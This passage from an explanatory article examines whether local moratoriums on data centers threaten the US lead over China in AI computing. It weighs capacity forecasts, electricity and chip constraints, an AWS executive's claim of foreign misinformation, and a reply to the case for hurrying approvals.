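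Estimates of the combined effect differ widely. In February the research firm Sightline Climate warned that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). News outlets later used a similar figure to claim that half of US capacity for the year would be late or canceled. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) traced that claim to a Bloomberg article about US dependence on Chinese electrical parts. SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the largest companies' 2026 capacity by only 1% in six months. Whichever estimate is right, US reliance on China for some of the equipment complicates the race argument.

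Ontiveros and colleagues think that processors and memory could replace buildings and power as the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. Local delays would then matter even less. Suppose chipmakers can fill 40 gigawatts of data centers in a year and developers are due to finish 42. If a town holds up 2 gigawatts, the country's computing power stays the same, because the other buildings can still hold all the chips.

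A delay can also have several causes. Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico for Oracle, has slipped from 2026 to 2029. Davis and Olson list local opposition, permits and power supply among the reasons, so attributing the full $165 billion to either local opposition or power supply alone would be overcounting.

### How far ahead of China the United States is

The United States has a large lead in data centers. The International Energy Agency estimated that American data centers used 45% of the electricity consumed by data centers worldwide in 2024, and Chinese ones 25%. The gap is wider for AI. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and Chinese companies have reasons to keep theirs secret, so the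 true gap could be smaller.

Construction forecasts suggest that the US lead in capacity is growing. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add about 50 gigawatts in 2027, though some news reports have presented this as a US figure. The top 20 American states account for 33.8 gigawatts of that, which leaves about 16 for China, every other country and the other 30 states. Even if the 2.3 gigawatts that local moratoriums have delayed never opened, those 20 states would still add nearly twice as much as everywhere else combined. This comparison assumes that the forecast counts Chinese sites properly, which is difficult to do from outside China.

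China's advantage is electricity. It added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50. Much of China's new capacity was solar, which produces less over a year than the same capacity of gas or nuclear, but China is still far better placed to power new data centers quickly. Its main problem has been getting advanced chips, which the United States began to restrict in 2022. If China gets enough of them, slow construction would harm the United States much more than it does now.

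### The claim about foreign misinformation

Garman wrote that there are "widespread reports" of various countries seeding misinformation about data centers to trick Americans into slowing down. He linked to sources for his figures on water but not for this claim, and he didn't name a country. *AWS CEO Matt Garman says hostile nations are 'intentionally seeding misinformation'* (Woollacott, 2026) went further than Garman did, describing his post as suggesting that hostile nations often prompt the protests.

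President Trump had made a similar claim, calling the opposition a "China PR thing". On 23 September the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that experts consider his claim exaggerated. Members of the House have asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign involvement, which is a sensible way to find out more, but the request doesn't show what the FBI knows.

At least one foreign government has probably posted about American data centers, since such campaigns often pick up whatever Americans are already arguing about. It is fairly easy to show that such posts exist, but much harder to show that they changed a vote in Santa Fe County, and nobody has done so. Data Center Watch found active opposition groups in 49 states in early 2026, and its first report had already traced the opposition largely to local concerns such as bills, water, noise and property values. Those concerns are enough to explain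 most of the opposition.

An official who suspects that a claim is false can check it. If a flyer puts a data center's water use at five million gallons a day, the water utility can say whether that is right. It doesn't matter much whether the flyer came from the Chinese government or a local resident.

### The case for hurrying, and the reply

A defender of Garman's position could accept all the figures above and still be worried. Projects opening in 2027 mostly got their approvals before the wave of moratoriums began, so we can't infer much from their progress about the moratoriums' effects. A campus takes 12 to 18 months to build, often after years of planning, so by the time a slowdown appears in the construction figures, it will be too late to prevent it. Moratoriums also spread from one town to the next, and the jump from eight to 173 in a year suggests how quickly. If AI speeds up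 research on AI, a country delayed by a year at the wrong moment might not catch up.

Temporary pauses can also last for decades. The debate brief *Resolved* cites nuclear power, where eight states still restrict new plants. California's ban will end only when the federal government has a permanent solution for nuclear waste, which it still doesn't have decades later. A moratorium with a vague condition for lifting it could last as long.

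The argument that blocked projects threaten the US lead in AI is a good one against long, open-ended freezes by large states, but a poor reason to approve a particular data center. One county's site is usually a tiny share of national capacity, and the developer can often build somewhere else. If every county had to say yes because the country needs data centers, companies would have no reason to offer good terms on water or noise. The argument also won't persuade people who want AI itself to slow down.

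Garman's comparison with the interstate highways supports this reply better than it supports his warning. In the 1960s and 1970s, residents of San Francisco, New Orleans and other cities stopped highways that would have cut through their neighborhoods, and the country still finished the system along other routes. Governments also had to pay the people whose land they took. If data centers are as important to the nation as Garman thinks, the nation or Amazon has a reason to compensate the people who live beside them.

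A local board can test how urgent a project is by asking the developer when the site will have power, when the chips will arrive, and when construction has to start to meet those dates. If the electricity won't arrive until 2030, the board has time to get the terms in writing.
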